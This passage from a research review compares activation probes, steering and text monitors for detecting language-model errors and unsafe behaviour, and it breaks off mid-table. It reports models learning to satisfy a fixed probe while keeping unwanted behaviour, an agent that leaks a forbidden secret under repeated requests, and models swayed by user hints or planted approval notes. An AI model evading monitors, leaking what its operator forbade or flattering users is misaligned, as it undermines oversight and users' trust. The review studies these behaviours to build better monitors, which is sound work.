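All of a triage model's misses need the same correction, a warning, whereas each wrong answer to a trivia question needs a different one. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, put 500 trivia questions to seven models, from GPT-2 Small with 117 million parameters to Qwen2.5-7B. They computed the difference between the average activations for right and wrong answers, and added multiples of it just before the model began its answer, using six strengths, three in each direction. None of the models' roughly 2,400 wrong answers became right at any strength.

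A correction rate of exactly 0% is hard to accept as reported. When a wrong answer is nearly tied with the right one, almost any disturbance can make the model switch. In tests by Sadeghi and Becker, a random push corrected 6% to 9% of the wrong answers for which the model had produced the right answer in at least one of five other attempts. Roy and colleagues also report 0% when the models sampled their words at random, although sampling alone corrects some wrong answers. They do not say how many outputs changed, and they did not test their code on a behaviour that steering is known to affect, so the edit may have had no effect on the text or turned it into nonsense.

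The zero effect that Basu and colleagues found with the autoencoder has the same weakness. They suggest that later layers compensated for the edit, but those layers would have had to cancel it in every case. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) shows how such a result can arise. In its experiment, steering had exactly no effect in two of seven runs until the researchers scaled its strength to the size of each model's activations.

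Even if the edit had worked as intended, it might not have helped much, because Roy and colleagues added the same vector for every question they put to a given model. Such a vector can make the model more cautious or more confident, but it can't supply the specific fact each question asks for, such as a river's name or a year.

Roy and colleagues also compared the probe with a simpler detector, the average probability that the model gave to the words of its own answer. This confidence score did better in the five models with at least 410 million parameters. Its AUROC was 0.752 for Qwen2.5-7B, against 0.671 for the probe, and 0.761 for Pythia-6.9B, against 0.660. (These figures come from the paper's results table; the abstract gives larger gaps.) Unlike the confidence score, the probe can produce a score before the answer starts, although its AUROC at that point was only 0.630 for Qwen2.5-7B.

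In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, Liu (2026) chose errors that ought to be easier to repair. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, answered each of 10,178 medical exam questions ten times. If at least six of the ten answers were right, Liu classed the wrong ones as "overthinking", since the model could evidently reach the right answer. A probe told overthinking from other errors with 71.6% accuracy. This is a weak signal, because always guessing the more common class would give 66.7%, and the probe found only 34% of the overthinking cases.

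Liu then tried 29 steering configurations on 1,273 new questions, varying the direction, the strength, and the number and position of the layers. None produced a reliable gain in accuracy. Steering against the specific type of error changed accuracy by −0.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.8 to +2.4), so a small benefit remains possible. Steering along the direction common to all error types lowered accuracy by 12.1 points. Unlike Roy and colleagues, Liu checked that the edits affected the output. Steering changed between 38% and 56% of the answers in the three conditions examined in detail, and the same code worked for steering refusals.

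The same activations were somewhat useful for deciding which answers to withhold. A probe trained to predict whether an answer was correct had an AUROC of 0.610 on the new questions, compared with 0.569 for the best of five other measures that needed no extra computation. Withholding the 40% of answers with the worst scores raised accuracy on the rest by 5.5 points, to 72.3%. The probe's AUROC was 0.716 on data more like its training set, so it lost about half of its advantage over chance on the new questions.

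In mathematics, the probes were much better, but steering still had little effect. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to predict whether a model's written solution would reach the wrong answer. The probe achieved an AUROC of 0.95 on Qwen2.5-3B. Removing its direction from the activations raised accuracy from 53% to at most 56%, and at the highest strength accuracy fell to 47%. Copying activations from a correct solution into a new attempt at the same problem cut accuracy from 65% to 35%. Blending the two sets of activations equally cut it to zero, apparently because the mixture no longer fitted the surrounding computation.

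Yuan and colleagues conclude that the error signal can be used to detect errors but not to correct them. Their results are slightly more mixed, because subtracting the error direction raised accuracy from 33% to 47% on problems that Qwen2.5-7B only sometimes solved. There were probably too few of these problems to rule out chance.

### Why decoding and steering come apart

A probe needs a direction that separates two groups of cases. Steering needs one that affects what the model does next, and the two can be unrelated. Suppose the tendency to give a warning depends on the activations *h* through *u* · *h*, for some direction *u*. Adding α*v* changes that tendency by

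α(*u* · *v*),

however well *v* separates hazards from harmless messages. If *v* is at right angles to *u*, the push has no effect. In a space of 3,584 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.017. A random push of length 10 therefore has about as much effect as a push of length 0.17 along *u*. (This holds only for small changes, because later layers do not respond in proportion to large ones.)

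A probe can find a direction that has no influence on the output if it detects something that only accompanies the property of interest. For example, if the triage probe partly recognised the physician's writing style, making a patient's message look more like the physician's writing would not necessarily produce a warning. Roy and colleagues suggest an explanation of this kind for their null result, but they also say they may have steered at the wrong place or strength.

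A direction may also affect the output but be only one of many influences on it. Basu and colleagues could detect hazards at all 28 layers of Qwen, with an AUROC of at least 0.95 at each. When they edited the last token at one layer, later layers could still attend to the unchanged activations for the rest of the message. They recommend trying edits at several layers at once. Liu did so for overthinking, and editing three or five layers together changed accuracy by +0.2 and −1.6 points, neither clearly different from zero. Redundancy across layers is therefore unlikely to fully explain why such edits fail, at least for that kind of error.

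Liu's results fit better with a third explanation, in which the error signal shares a direction with computations that the model needs. For each of three types of error, Liu subtracted the average activations for wrong answers from the average for right ones. The three vectors were nearly parallel. About 12% of a typical vector's squared length was specific to its error type, and the rest lay along a shared direction. Steering against overthinking therefore also disturbs whatever else that shared direction affects. When Liu removed the overthinking direction from the activations, accuracy fell by 3.6 points, while removing random directions made almost no difference on average. The model's answers therefore depend on the overthinking direction, but the test does not establish what that direction does. By contrast, the vector for refusal was 99.9% specific, and refusal could be steered. Liu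 suggests checking specificity before trying to steer, but that advice rests on a comparison of two behaviours.

A probe may also detect an error too late for steering to prevent it. From activations at the end of the question, Liu's probe identified overthinking with only 54.4% accuracy, compared with 50% by chance. It was more accurate at the end of the answer, but by then the mistake was already in the text. Detection at that point can still support a decision to withhold the answer.

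Some of these obstacles may be specific to fixed vectors. Liu also trained a small network to compute a different change for each set of activations. It corrected 140 wrong answers but made 104 correct ones wrong, a net gain of 2.8 points.

### Where steering works

Steering has worked better when the same change suits many cases. Inference-time intervention, Li and co-workers' method from 2023, improved a model's results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. A general push towards truthfulness can help with such questions if the model already has the right answer available. The choice of direction still matters. Sadeghi and Becker compared the best probe's direction with the difference between average activations on the same questions, at strengths that disturbed unrelated text equally. The probe's direction shifted the balance between true and false answers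 21% to 64% as much as the difference between averages did.

Steering can also change how often a model refuses prompts, sometimes with serious side effects. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) strengthened a single refusal feature, which raised the model's refusal rate on unsafe prompts from 58% to 96%. It also raised the refusal rate on safe prompts from 6% to 68% and lowered the model's score on a broad knowledge test from 69% to 36%. Steering only after a classifier had judged the prompt unsafe kept most of the benefit and avoided most of the side effects. The model then refused 86% of unsafe prompts and 9% of safe ones, and its knowledge score was 66%.

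Steering can also make a model decline to answer. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) tested one published method and found that it raised abstentions from 132 to 316 out of 400 questions. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that steering the confidence of Gemma 3 27B changed how often it abstained, so at least one signal that can be read from activations also influences behaviour.

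Abstention is most useful when the model would otherwise have been wrong. Sadeghi and Becker steered three models towards "unknown" on factual questions. Abstentions rose by 18 to 44 percentage points among wrong answers that the models gave inconsistently, but by only 2 to 5 points among those they repeated consistently. Steering therefore left most of the confident mistakes in place, and these are the ones users are least likely to question. Where the model could have given the right answer, steering produced it in 3% to 11% of cases, about as often as steering in a random direction did. Like a flag, an abstention still leaves someone else to find the answer.

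A few studies from 2025 and 2026 do report that steering corrects errors. Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues (2025), in *To Steer or Not to Steer?*, use a probe that estimates the chance of an error. If the estimate is above a limit *a*, their method adds the smallest vector that brings it down to *a*. For a linear probe with weights *w* and constant *b*, that vector is

*v* = −[(*w* · *h* + *b*) − ln(*a* / (1 − *a*))] *w* / |*w*|².

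Hedström and colleagues use a method that adjusts the model's activations more strongly the further the probe's score is above a limit. It leaves cases below the limit unchanged and abstains when it finds no confident correction. They report that it reduced errors across several datasets without worsening overall performance. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) calls the method's accuracy gains notable, but points out that it is mainly for tasks with labelled answers and does not directly address open-ended text.

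*Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons* (2026) reports a similar result on reasoning problems. Steering corrected some wrong answers but also made some right ones wrong, so the researchers added a classifier that predicts from the question whether the model will fail, and steered only when it predicted failure. The classifier's AUROC was 0.83 on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Steering can also improve answers indirectly. In *ChainSearch* (2026), steering a model to reflect more can improve its answers, although the direction represents reflection and not correctness.

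Nearly all of these experiments used open models far smaller than today's leading systems, and steering may work differently in larger or better-trained models. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), probe-guided steering became more effective as a model's training progressed.

Steering only the flagged cases avoids much of the damage, provided the flag is accurate. *Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) tested this on models that had answered a multiple-choice question and were then told by the user, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Without steering, and with no room to reason before answering again, Qwen3-4B abandoned 6.1% of its right answers and corrected 13.8% of its wrong ones. When steered to stand firm, it abandoned none of its right answers but corrected only 1.5% of its wrong ones, so overall accuracy did not change.

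Lee then applied the push only when a classifier predicted that the first answer was right. In some versions, Lee pushed the other way when the classifier did not predict this. The classifier's AUROC was 0.81, and accuracy rose by at most 0.4 points. With perfect knowledge of which answers were right, the same approach would have raised accuracy by 6.9 points. The classifier in the refusal experiment had an easier task because it only had to detect unsafe prompts, while Lee's had to predict whether the model's answer was correct.

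## Automatic responses to a flag

Steering changes the activations that produce an answer. Software can also respond to a probe's flag without changing the activations or involving a human reviewer. It can withhold the answer, search for documents, sample again or pass the question to a stronger model. If the flag is false, each of these responses does some harm, from a few seconds' delay to the loss of a correct answer.

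### Withholding the answer

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to score each token as a model writes, looking for invented names, dates and citations. The training labels came from Claude 4 Sonnet, which searched the web for each such detail. When the researchers planted 904 errors in passages from Wikipedia, this labelling system found 81% of them, but it also rejected 16% of the unchanged details. The best probe caught 72% of the invented details in long answers from Llama-3.3-70B at a 10% false-alarm rate. (This version also trains small additions to the model's own layers, so it changes the model slightly.)

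Obeso and colleagues then tested abstention on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. As soon as the probe's score for any token passed a threshold, the software stopped the model and substituted a reply such as "I don't know". Without the probe, Llama attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Lower thresholds made the remaining answers more reliable, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also removed about half of the correct answers. The researchers consider this impractical for users who expect both accuracy and help.

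Scoring every token adds to the loss. Gao calculates that a 5% false-alarm rate per check becomes a 40% chance of at least one false alarm over ten independent checks. Whether the loss is acceptable depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. At 30% accuracy, never answering is better than always answering if the harm from a wrong answer is more than 43% of the benefit from a right one. Liu's probe for medical exam questions involves the same trade-off.

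### Searching or asking a stronger model

Retrieval adds passages from a search to the model's input, so it can supply a missing fact, which a fixed steering vector cannot do. Searching for every question is simpler to build, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that it can reduce accuracy as well as efficiency. A false flag therefore triggers an unnecessary search, which may turn a right answer into a wrong one. *When to Retrieve During Reasoning* (2026) uses the model's uncertainty between reasoning steps to decide when to search.

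The best controlled evidence comes from a system that uses both web search and a stronger model when a probe raises a flag. In *Local or Escalate?*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on about 5,200 examples to predict whether MiniCPM-o 4.5, a small model that holds spoken conversations, would answer wrongly. The probe scores the activations when the model switches from listening to speaking. If the score is high, the model asks the user to wait while GPT-5.5 prepares an answer, then reads that answer aloud. The results below are for 240 test questions.

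| Questions handed over | Accuracy | Mean wait | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.1% | 1.1 s | 0 |
| Random half (calculated) | 60.8% | – | – |
| Half, chosen by the probe | 69.2% | 6.0 s | 1.2 cents |
| All | 79.6% | 8.7 s | 1.8 cents |

Giving GPT-5.5 the questions the probe chose gained 27 points, but giving it a random half of the questions would have gained almost 19. About 70% of the improvement therefore came from using GPT-5.5 so often, and 30% from the probe's choice of questions. On four other question sets, the probe's advantage over random choice averaged 7 points.

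A false flag costs about two cents, adds about nine seconds, and sends the user's question to another company's stronger model. This is much less harmful than losing a correct answer, provided that model is usually right. The probe was good at identifying questions that would get a specific but wrong answer (AUROC 0.81). It was no better than chance at detecting mistakes in multi-step reasoning, perhaps because they had not yet happened when it scored the activations.

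He and colleagues also asked GPT-5.4 mini to judge from a transcript whether the small model would fail. On three question sets, accuracy was 77.3% with GPT-5.4 mini's judgements and 80.8% with the probe. Using GPT-5.4 mini also added 0.64 seconds on questions that the small model answered under both systems. However, the probe was trained on thousands of labelled examples, while GPT-5.4 mini had no training for the task.

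Handing a question to a stronger model helps only if that model gets it right, so a probe should predict more than the weaker model's failure. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) describes a probe trained to predict whether a handover is needed. On 72 arithmetic problems, its AUROC was 0.895, compared with 0.733 for a measure of disagreement among sampled answers. Accuracy rose only from 57.7% to 61.5%, which would fit 15 and 16 right answers out of 26, so the gain may be a single problem.

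### Sampling again

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so a second attempt may succeed where the first failed. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026) tested this on arithmetic problems with an error planted in an earlier step. Its probes detected the errors with an AUROC above 0.98 in all five model variants, but were no better than chance at predicting which errors would spoil the final answer.

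One response to a flag was to regenerate the previous step. This made correct answers wrong nearly as often as it fixed wrong ones. It also cut the probe's firing rate from at least 96% to between 32% and 39% without improving accuracy.

Sampling several versions of the current step and keeping the one with the lowest probe score worked better, producing a net gain in all three models with complete results. On Llama-3.1-8B it corrected four wrong answers and made no correct answers wrong, although a split that lopsided would occur by chance one time in eight. It used roughly ten times as much compute. As with steering, the same probe cannot then be used to judge whether the answer improved.

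Some errors will persist no matter how many times the model resamples. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites research that distinguishes reasoning failures that resampling fixes from those it does not.

### An accurate critic that lowers success

An AI agent works through a task in many steps, so a system can interrupt it before it fails. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of such interruptions, using the critic with an AUROC of 0.94 that Gao cites. This critic is a text monitor, a small language model that judges the agent's steps, but the findings also apply to probes because they concern what happens after the flag.

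When the critic estimated a chance of failure above 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning. It could intervene up to three times per run. The table gives each agent's success rate without the critic, and then the range across four versions of the intervention.

| Tasks | Qwen-3-8B | GLM-4.7 | MiniMax-M2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 57% → 50–55% | 70% → 67–70% | 64% → 35–39% |
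| GAIA (general assistant tasks) | 19% → 9–15% | 34% → 23–31% | 47% → 12–17% |
| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | 6% → 7–9% | 15% → 13–16% | 16% → 15–17% |

As with steering, the result depends on how many failing runs interruptions correct and how many successful runs they spoil. Let *p* be the share of runs that fail without interruption, *r* the share of those failing runs that interruptions correct, and *d* the share of otherwise successful runs that they spoil. Interruptions raise the success rate only if *p* > *d*/(*r* + *d*).

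In a pilot with Qwen on 50 ALFWorld tasks, the agent failed 89% of the time. Interruptions rescued 12% of the runs that would have failed and broke 56% of those that would have succeeded, so they produce a net gain only if the agent fails more than 82% of the time (0.56/0.68). At the pilot's failure rate, interruptions would rescue about 11 of every 100 runs and break about 6, for a net gain of about 5. If the agent failed half the time and the other rates stayed the same, interruptions would rescue 6 runs and break 28.

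In practice the other rates also vary. The pilot's rates predict a loss of 27 points on HotPotQA, where Qwen fails 43% of the time, but the actual loss was 2 to 7 points. The failure rate therefore predicts whether the effect is positive or negative only if *r* and *d* are known for the same agent and the same kind of task. Vasudev and colleagues recommend measuring all three in a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks. Even a pilot of that size gives only a rough estimate of *d* if the agent rarely succeeds, since their own pilot produced only about five successes per pass.

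Even a critic that interrupted only the HotPotQA runs that were going to fail would have raised success by just 4 to 8 points. For Qwen, this means that undoing an action rescued only about 18% of failing runs. Choosing perfectly between two finished runs would have added 7 to 11 points without disturbing either run. Nearly all the harm on HotPotQA came from interruptions in the first two steps, when the agent was about to succeed, so waiting longer to interrupt would have avoided much of it.

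The AUROC may also be a poor measure of how well a critic can tell whether a particular run needs help. A critic can score well by recognising difficult tasks, even if it cannot tell a good attempt at a task from a bad one. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) separates these two abilities by comparing successful and failed runs of the same task.

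### Probe scores as training rewards

A developer can also use a probe to change the model permanently. In reinforcement learning, the model produces many outputs, each is scored, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. A probe can supply the score with little compute. Its mistakes then have wider effects than a false flag on one answer, because training builds them into the model's weights.

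*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, used this method to reduce hallucinations in Gemma 3 12B. Two probes locate doubtful claims in the model's answers. The model then chooses whether to keep, retract or correct each claim, and two other probes score its retractions and corrections. All four probes were trained on labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could search the web. Computing the rewards for 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for using Gemini directly.

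The full system reduced hallucinations by 58%. Training the model to invent less accounted for 10 percentage points of this, the corrections themselves for 13, and inserting them while the model was still writing for the remaining 35, because this made the rest of the answer more accurate. Much of the benefit did not require training, since the same monitoring and inserted corrections reduced the original model's hallucinations by roughly 31%. Gemini also graded the final results, so any systematic errors in its labels could have favoured the system.

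About 15% of the flags were on supported claims. The model could keep such a claim, but it might also retract something true. The system also missed 44% of the hallucinations, and the model mishandled 42% of those the system caught.

### Whether the probe still works afterwards

Training a model on a probe's signal may repair the model, but it may also make the probe a less trustworthy monitor, as with MacDermott's misalignment test.

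Prasad and colleagues reduced this risk by computing the rewards from a frozen copy of the original model, which read the trained model's text. After training, the reward probes selected good corrections equally well from the trained model's activations and from the original's. This is encouraging but not a demanding test, because the training never rewarded changes in the activations themselves. The researchers also warn that longer training might give a different result.

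*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes a harder test, in which training acts directly on the activations that the probe scores. Models can learn to satisfy a fixed probe while keeping much of the unwanted behaviour, so the researchers also updated the probe throughout training. With updated probes, Qwen3-14B's score on a test of honesty under pressure rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe, and to 0.75 with several. Newly trained probes still detected dishonesty afterwards, with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99 before training.

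The same method made other models less harmful, but one answered a request for bomb-making instructions with a recipe for chicken fajitas, and many other replies were garbled. New probes for harmfulness had an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90, close to the original 0.88 and 0.89, so the information was still in the activations. However, a developer would have to train new probes to recover it. The labelled examples for the new probes came from the same source as those used before.

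### Holding out a separate probe

Another safeguard is to keep one probe out of training and use it only for checking. Wehner and Fritz (2025) tested this on Gemma 3 1B in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*. The model wrote five replies to each prompt, and either a text classifier or one or more probes picked the least and most toxic. Training then made the least toxic replies more likely. Before training, 23% of replies were toxic. The last three columns give the AUROC of different probes after training.

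| Source of the training signal | Toxic replies | Probes used in training | Held-out probes | New probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Both the held-out probes and the probes used in training remained accurate after probe-based training, so the experiment cannot show whether a held-out probe would reveal a failure. Surprisingly, the held-out probes did worst after training with the text classifier, which involved no probe. Any training can change the activations a probe depends on, so keeping a probe out of training does not guarantee that it stays accurate.

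Wehner and Fritz also tried adding the probe's score directly to the training objective. This lowered the AUROC of the probes used in training from 0.974 to between 0.942 and 0.958. Held-out probes scored about the same, between 0.943 and 0.947. Newly trained probes scored between 0.957 and 0.973, so retraining was at least as useful as holding a probe out.

These results all come from a single training run per condition on a very small model, and they concern a behaviour that a text classifier can already detect. Retraining a probe also requires new labels, which are easy to get for toxic language but much harder to get for deception that nobody has noticed. A held-out probe can produce scores without new labels, but the developer needs some to tell whether those scores are still accurate.

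## Laboratory comparisons of probes with monitors that read text

Most experiments that compare probes with text monitors score each detector separately and do not check whether the two miss the same cases. Many also train the probe on thousands of labelled examples but give the text monitor only an instruction, so the probe may do better because of this training rather than because it reads activations.

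### Probes against language models of different sizes

In June 2025, McKenzie and colleagues compared probes that detect high-stakes conversations against language-model monitors of 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They trained the probes on about 8,000 synthetic examples written by GPT-4o, then tested both on six other datasets with about 6,500 items in total. These included medical transcripts, mental health discussions and attempts in several languages to provoke harmful replies. Five datasets contain text from real use, and the sixth is synthetic.

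GPT-4o also labelled the test items, and the researchers kept only those with clear labels. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues report in a summary of the work that human labels matched GPT-4o's 86.7% of the time, while human labellers agreed with each other 77.6% of the time. Even so, a probe could score well partly by learning GPT-4o's notion of high stakes.

The researchers tried six ways of combining the activations from different tokens. One of the best, the attention probe, learns two vectors. The vector *v* measures how alarming each token is, and *q* determines how much that token counts. If *h*ᵢ is the activation at token *i*, the score before the final conversion to a probability is essentially

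Σᵢ *a*ᵢ (*v* · *h*ᵢ) + *b*, where *a*ᵢ = exp(*q* · *h*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*q* · *h*ⱼ).

The best probes had a mean AUROC above 0.91 across the six datasets. They outperformed the 1-billion-parameter models, as well as Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B when those models received only an instruction. Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B, given only an instruction, did better than the probes, and so did Llama-3.1-8B after fine-tuning on the synthetic examples.

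The ranking changes when the threshold is strict enough to limit false alarms to 1%. The best text monitor then caught 55% of high-stakes cases, compared with 43% for the probe. Llama-3.1-8B, given only an instruction, also caught more than the probes did, despite its lower AUROC. This can happen because AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that would raise too many alarms to be usable.

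Probes improve considerably when their training data includes even a few examples from the setting where they will run. Adding 32 such examples to the synthetic training data raised mean AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and adding 256 raised it above 0.97, higher than any of the text monitors. However, the text monitors were not fine-tuned on the same examples, which might have improved them as much.

Differences in training data may also explain why two studies from 2025 seem to disagree. Tillman and Mossing, in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, found that probes could substantially outperform simply asking the model, given enough training data. McKenzie and colleagues needed examples from the test setting to get that result. McKenzie's team points out that Tillman and Mossing trained on real data closer to their test cases, and that it had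 tuned its own instructions to the text monitors much more.

### Alarming words in harmless sentences

McKenzie and colleagues also wrote roughly 100 difficult prompts by hand. In one, a user asked whether it was very wrong to have gone through emergency exit doors to collect a food delivery. The probe classified the prompt as high-stakes, but no longer did so when the researchers deleted the word "emergency". They had tried to prevent this reliance on single words by training a simple classifier on word counts and removing the synthetic examples that it classified most easily.

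Reassuring words can make the probe miss harmful requests. Prompts that recommended "responsible money laundering" could get past it, as could some dangerous requests phrased as jokes. One prompt asked for a three-day itinerary in Barcelona and then for instructions on harassing people in the street, and the harmless part lowered the score.

The attention probe's two vectors show how such a miss can happen. In a prompt about a signal jammer, one vector scored the word "jammer" as alarming, but the other, *q*, gave the most weight to "research" and "purposes", so the weighted sum was low. A text monitor can make similar mistakes, so these examples do not show whether the two kinds of detector fail on the same prompts.

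### Do they miss the same cases?

*Activation Monitoring* (Patel and Wang, 2024) reported that the errors of its probes were uncorrelated with those of text classifiers. It also found probes competitive in accuracy and harder to fool with adversarial prompts.

That result is now mainly of historical interest, because both the models and the text classifiers have changed so much. It is also surprising, because detectors tend to struggle with the same cases. A figure that combines misses with false alarms can hide a correlation between the misses alone.

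McKenzie and colleagues found indirect evidence that probes and text-reading monitors make different errors. Averaging the probe's score with that of a fine-tuned 1-billion-parameter model gave better results than the probe alone, even though the small model performed worse than the probe on its own. In another pairing, a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B rechecked only the 40% of cases where the probe was least certain, and this was as accurate as running the Llama model on every case.

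Averaging two text monitors with different training can also cancel some of their errors, so the gain from averaging a probe with a text monitor may not come from the activations. No pairing did better than running Llama-3.3-70B alone on every case.

A more direct test is to add activations to a monitor that already has the full text and measure how much it improves. Researchers studying deception call this improvement a black-to-white boost, because a "black-box" monitor has no access to the model's internals and a "white-box" monitor does. The size of the boost depends on how good the text monitor already was.

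Gao therefore used fairly strong text monitors. For one set of agent tasks, the monitor combined word frequencies, information about the tools and three forecasts from a 14-billion-parameter language model. Another classifier then combined the text and activation scores. The text monitors varied in strength across Gao's four settings, so only the improvement within each setting is meaningful.

### Labels can matter more than activations

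Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, separated the effect of training from that of activations. In each of six simulated workplaces, an AI agent held a secret, such as a software access token, that its operator had told it never to share. A second agent spent up to 20 rounds asking for the secret. The agent holding it often refused several times before giving in.

The probe scored the activations at the last token of the agent's input, before the agent wrote anything. Raghav compared it with two text monitors. One was Jev, a commercial language model, which was asked whether the next reply would reveal the secret and was given no training examples. The other was a classifier based on word frequencies, which had the same labelled examples as the probe. Each detector was tested on comparisons between moments in the same scenario and round, so it could not improve its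 score by learning that leaks tend to happen early.

| Detector | Trained on labelled examples | AUROC, Qwen3-32B agent |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Yes | 0.98 |
| Word-frequency classifier | Yes | 0.96 |
| Jev | No | 0.75 |

The probe caught 82% of the leaks at a threshold that flagged 5% of the agent's turns in conversations where nobody asked for the secret. Jev caught 26% at a similar flag rate. Raghav also tested a classifier that only weighs words, and it came close to the probe in AUROC, so the comparison with Jev alone would have overstated how much the activations reveal beyond the text. The version of the classifier that did best on this agent used only the latest message the agent had received.

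This test included only 38 leaks, so the remaining difference of 0.02 is uncertain. The test episodes also used the same six scenarios as the training data. When Raghav held out whole scenarios during development, the probe's AUROC was 0.96.

Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues also found that word-frequency classifiers and attention probes both did better on average across seven tasks than language models acting as monitors. The language models improved when given a few examples but still did worse than the other two methods. Seven tasks are too few to rank the methods with much confidence.

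The amount of text a baseline receives also affects whether the comparison is fair. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports that probes did only modestly better than a word-frequency classifier before a model began reasoning, and substantially better afterwards. But the classifier received only the original prompt, while the later activations also reflected the reasoning. The classifier might have done as well as the probes if it had also received the written reasoning.

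### A probe on a model that reads the transcript

*Agent Safety From Within* (September 2026), by Difan Jiao and Ashton Anderson, has the most detailed comparison of probes with purpose-built safety classifiers. They gave records of AI agents using tools to guard models, which are language models trained to label content as safe or unsafe.

One experiment used 180 pairs of records that had the same messages and actions and differed only in the description of a tool. In one pair, an agent logs in to a Twitter account with the user's name and password. The safe version of the tool's documentation explains which field is which. In the unsafe version, the fields are called "u" and "p" and have no explanation, so the password could end up in the wrong place.

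The outputs of three guard models ranked the unsafe record above the safe one no more often than chance. A direction in the activations, computed from other pairs, ranked up to 94% of pairs correctly in the guard models and 98% in general-purpose models. To check that the direction did not simply detect poor documentation, Jiao and Anderson made the same edit to a tool the agent never used. The direction then ranked the edited record higher only 54% of the time.

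The activations therefore contained the distinction, but this does not mean the guards failed at their intended task. They were trained mostly to detect harmful content, and many people would not call an action unsafe because a tool is poorly documented. The direction, however, was derived from labelled examples of exactly this problem.

A second experiment covered 9,487 records from six benchmarks. The table gives the average macro-F1 on the test portions. Macro-F1 combines sensitivity and positive predictive value into one score for each class, then averages the scores for safe and unsafe records.

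| Detector | Trained on these benchmarks | Mean macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Best guard model, as released | No | 62.3 |
| Best guard model, thresholds adjusted | Thresholds only | 65.5 |
| Linear probe on Qwen3-4B | Yes | 80.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, fully fine-tuned | Yes | 84.2 |
| Refined probes on several layers of Qwen3-4B | Yes | 86.2 |

An ordinary text monitor made by full fine-tuning beat the linear probe when both were trained on the same data. The refined probes did slightly better than fine-tuning on Qwen3-4B and slightly worse on Llama-3.1-8B. As in Raghav's experiment, most of the advantage over existing monitors came from training on similar examples.

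These probes also have no access to the agent itself. They use the activations of a separate model as it processes the agent's transcript, so the whole system is a text monitor that gives its verdict through a probe instead of in words. This is a good way to improve a text monitor, but it provides little evidence about whether the agent's own activations would reveal anything more.

### Errors that output confidence misses

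Goel and colleagues (August 2026) used probes on the monitored model's own activations to detect planted arithmetic errors. They compared the probes with six measures of the model's uncertainty about its own words, such as the average probability of the tokens it chose.

The best of these measures had an AUROC between 0.57 and 0.69, depending on the model variant, compared with more than 0.98 for the probes. Hedging could not serve as a warning either, because the four variants without extended reasoning never hedged in 258 responses each.

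Goel and colleagues ran two checks to see whether the probe had just memorised patterns. They first put all versions of each problem in either the training set or the test set, never both. AUROC changed by no more than 0.003. They then trained the probe on four types of error, such as a wrong unit or an answer ten times too large, and tested it on a fifth type. AUROC stayed above 0.91 for every error type and model, which suggests that the probe detects something common to different errors.

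However, a planted error is visible in the transcript, so a text monitor that redid the arithmetic would find it. The study did not include such a monitor. The result shows that a probe can detect errors that the model's confidence does not reveal, but not that it can detect errors that cannot be found by reading the text.

Output confidence can also account for much of what a probe detects. *Architecture Determines Observability in Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) tested how well activations predict the quality of a model's choice of each token. Controlling for the model's confidence and the overall size of its activations removed 57.7% of the probes' signal on average across 13 models. The amount that remained depended on the model's architecture and training. In Roy and colleagues' trivia experiment, confidence alone outperformed the probe in the larger models.

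### Replaying the conversation

People often describe activations as a unique source of information about a model. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (October 2026), James Oldfield and co-workers tested one version of this idea by asking whether a monitor needs the activations that produced a model's behaviour, or whether activations from a similar run would be enough.

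In the main task, a model reads a post from an online forum and decides whether the writer was in the wrong. The user hints at which answer they prefer, and the monitor has to predict whether the model would have answered differently without the hint. To label the cases, the researchers ran each one with and without the hint, and kept only those in which the model gave the user's preferred answer. In a similar second task, an agent reviews a proposed code change, with a planted note stating that a human has already approved it.

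The monitors were more powerful than linear probes. Each consisted of small additions to the model's own weights, which were switched on only after the model had answered. The monitor then answered a yes-or-no question using everything the model had computed up to that point. As a check, the researchers added a random vector to the activations, with its sign either unchanged or reversed. The monitors learned to identify which version had been added, although nothing in the text indicated it.

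The researchers then trained separate monitors on three altered versions of each conversation, each to predict what had happened in the original. In the first version, another language model paraphrased the text. The second put the exact text of the whole conversation inside a single user message. The third kept the text and the format but began with an instruction saying that the conversation was a replay. The table shows the mean AUROC on the forum task over five training runs.

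| Basis for the prediction | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma 4 12B | Gemma 4 31B |
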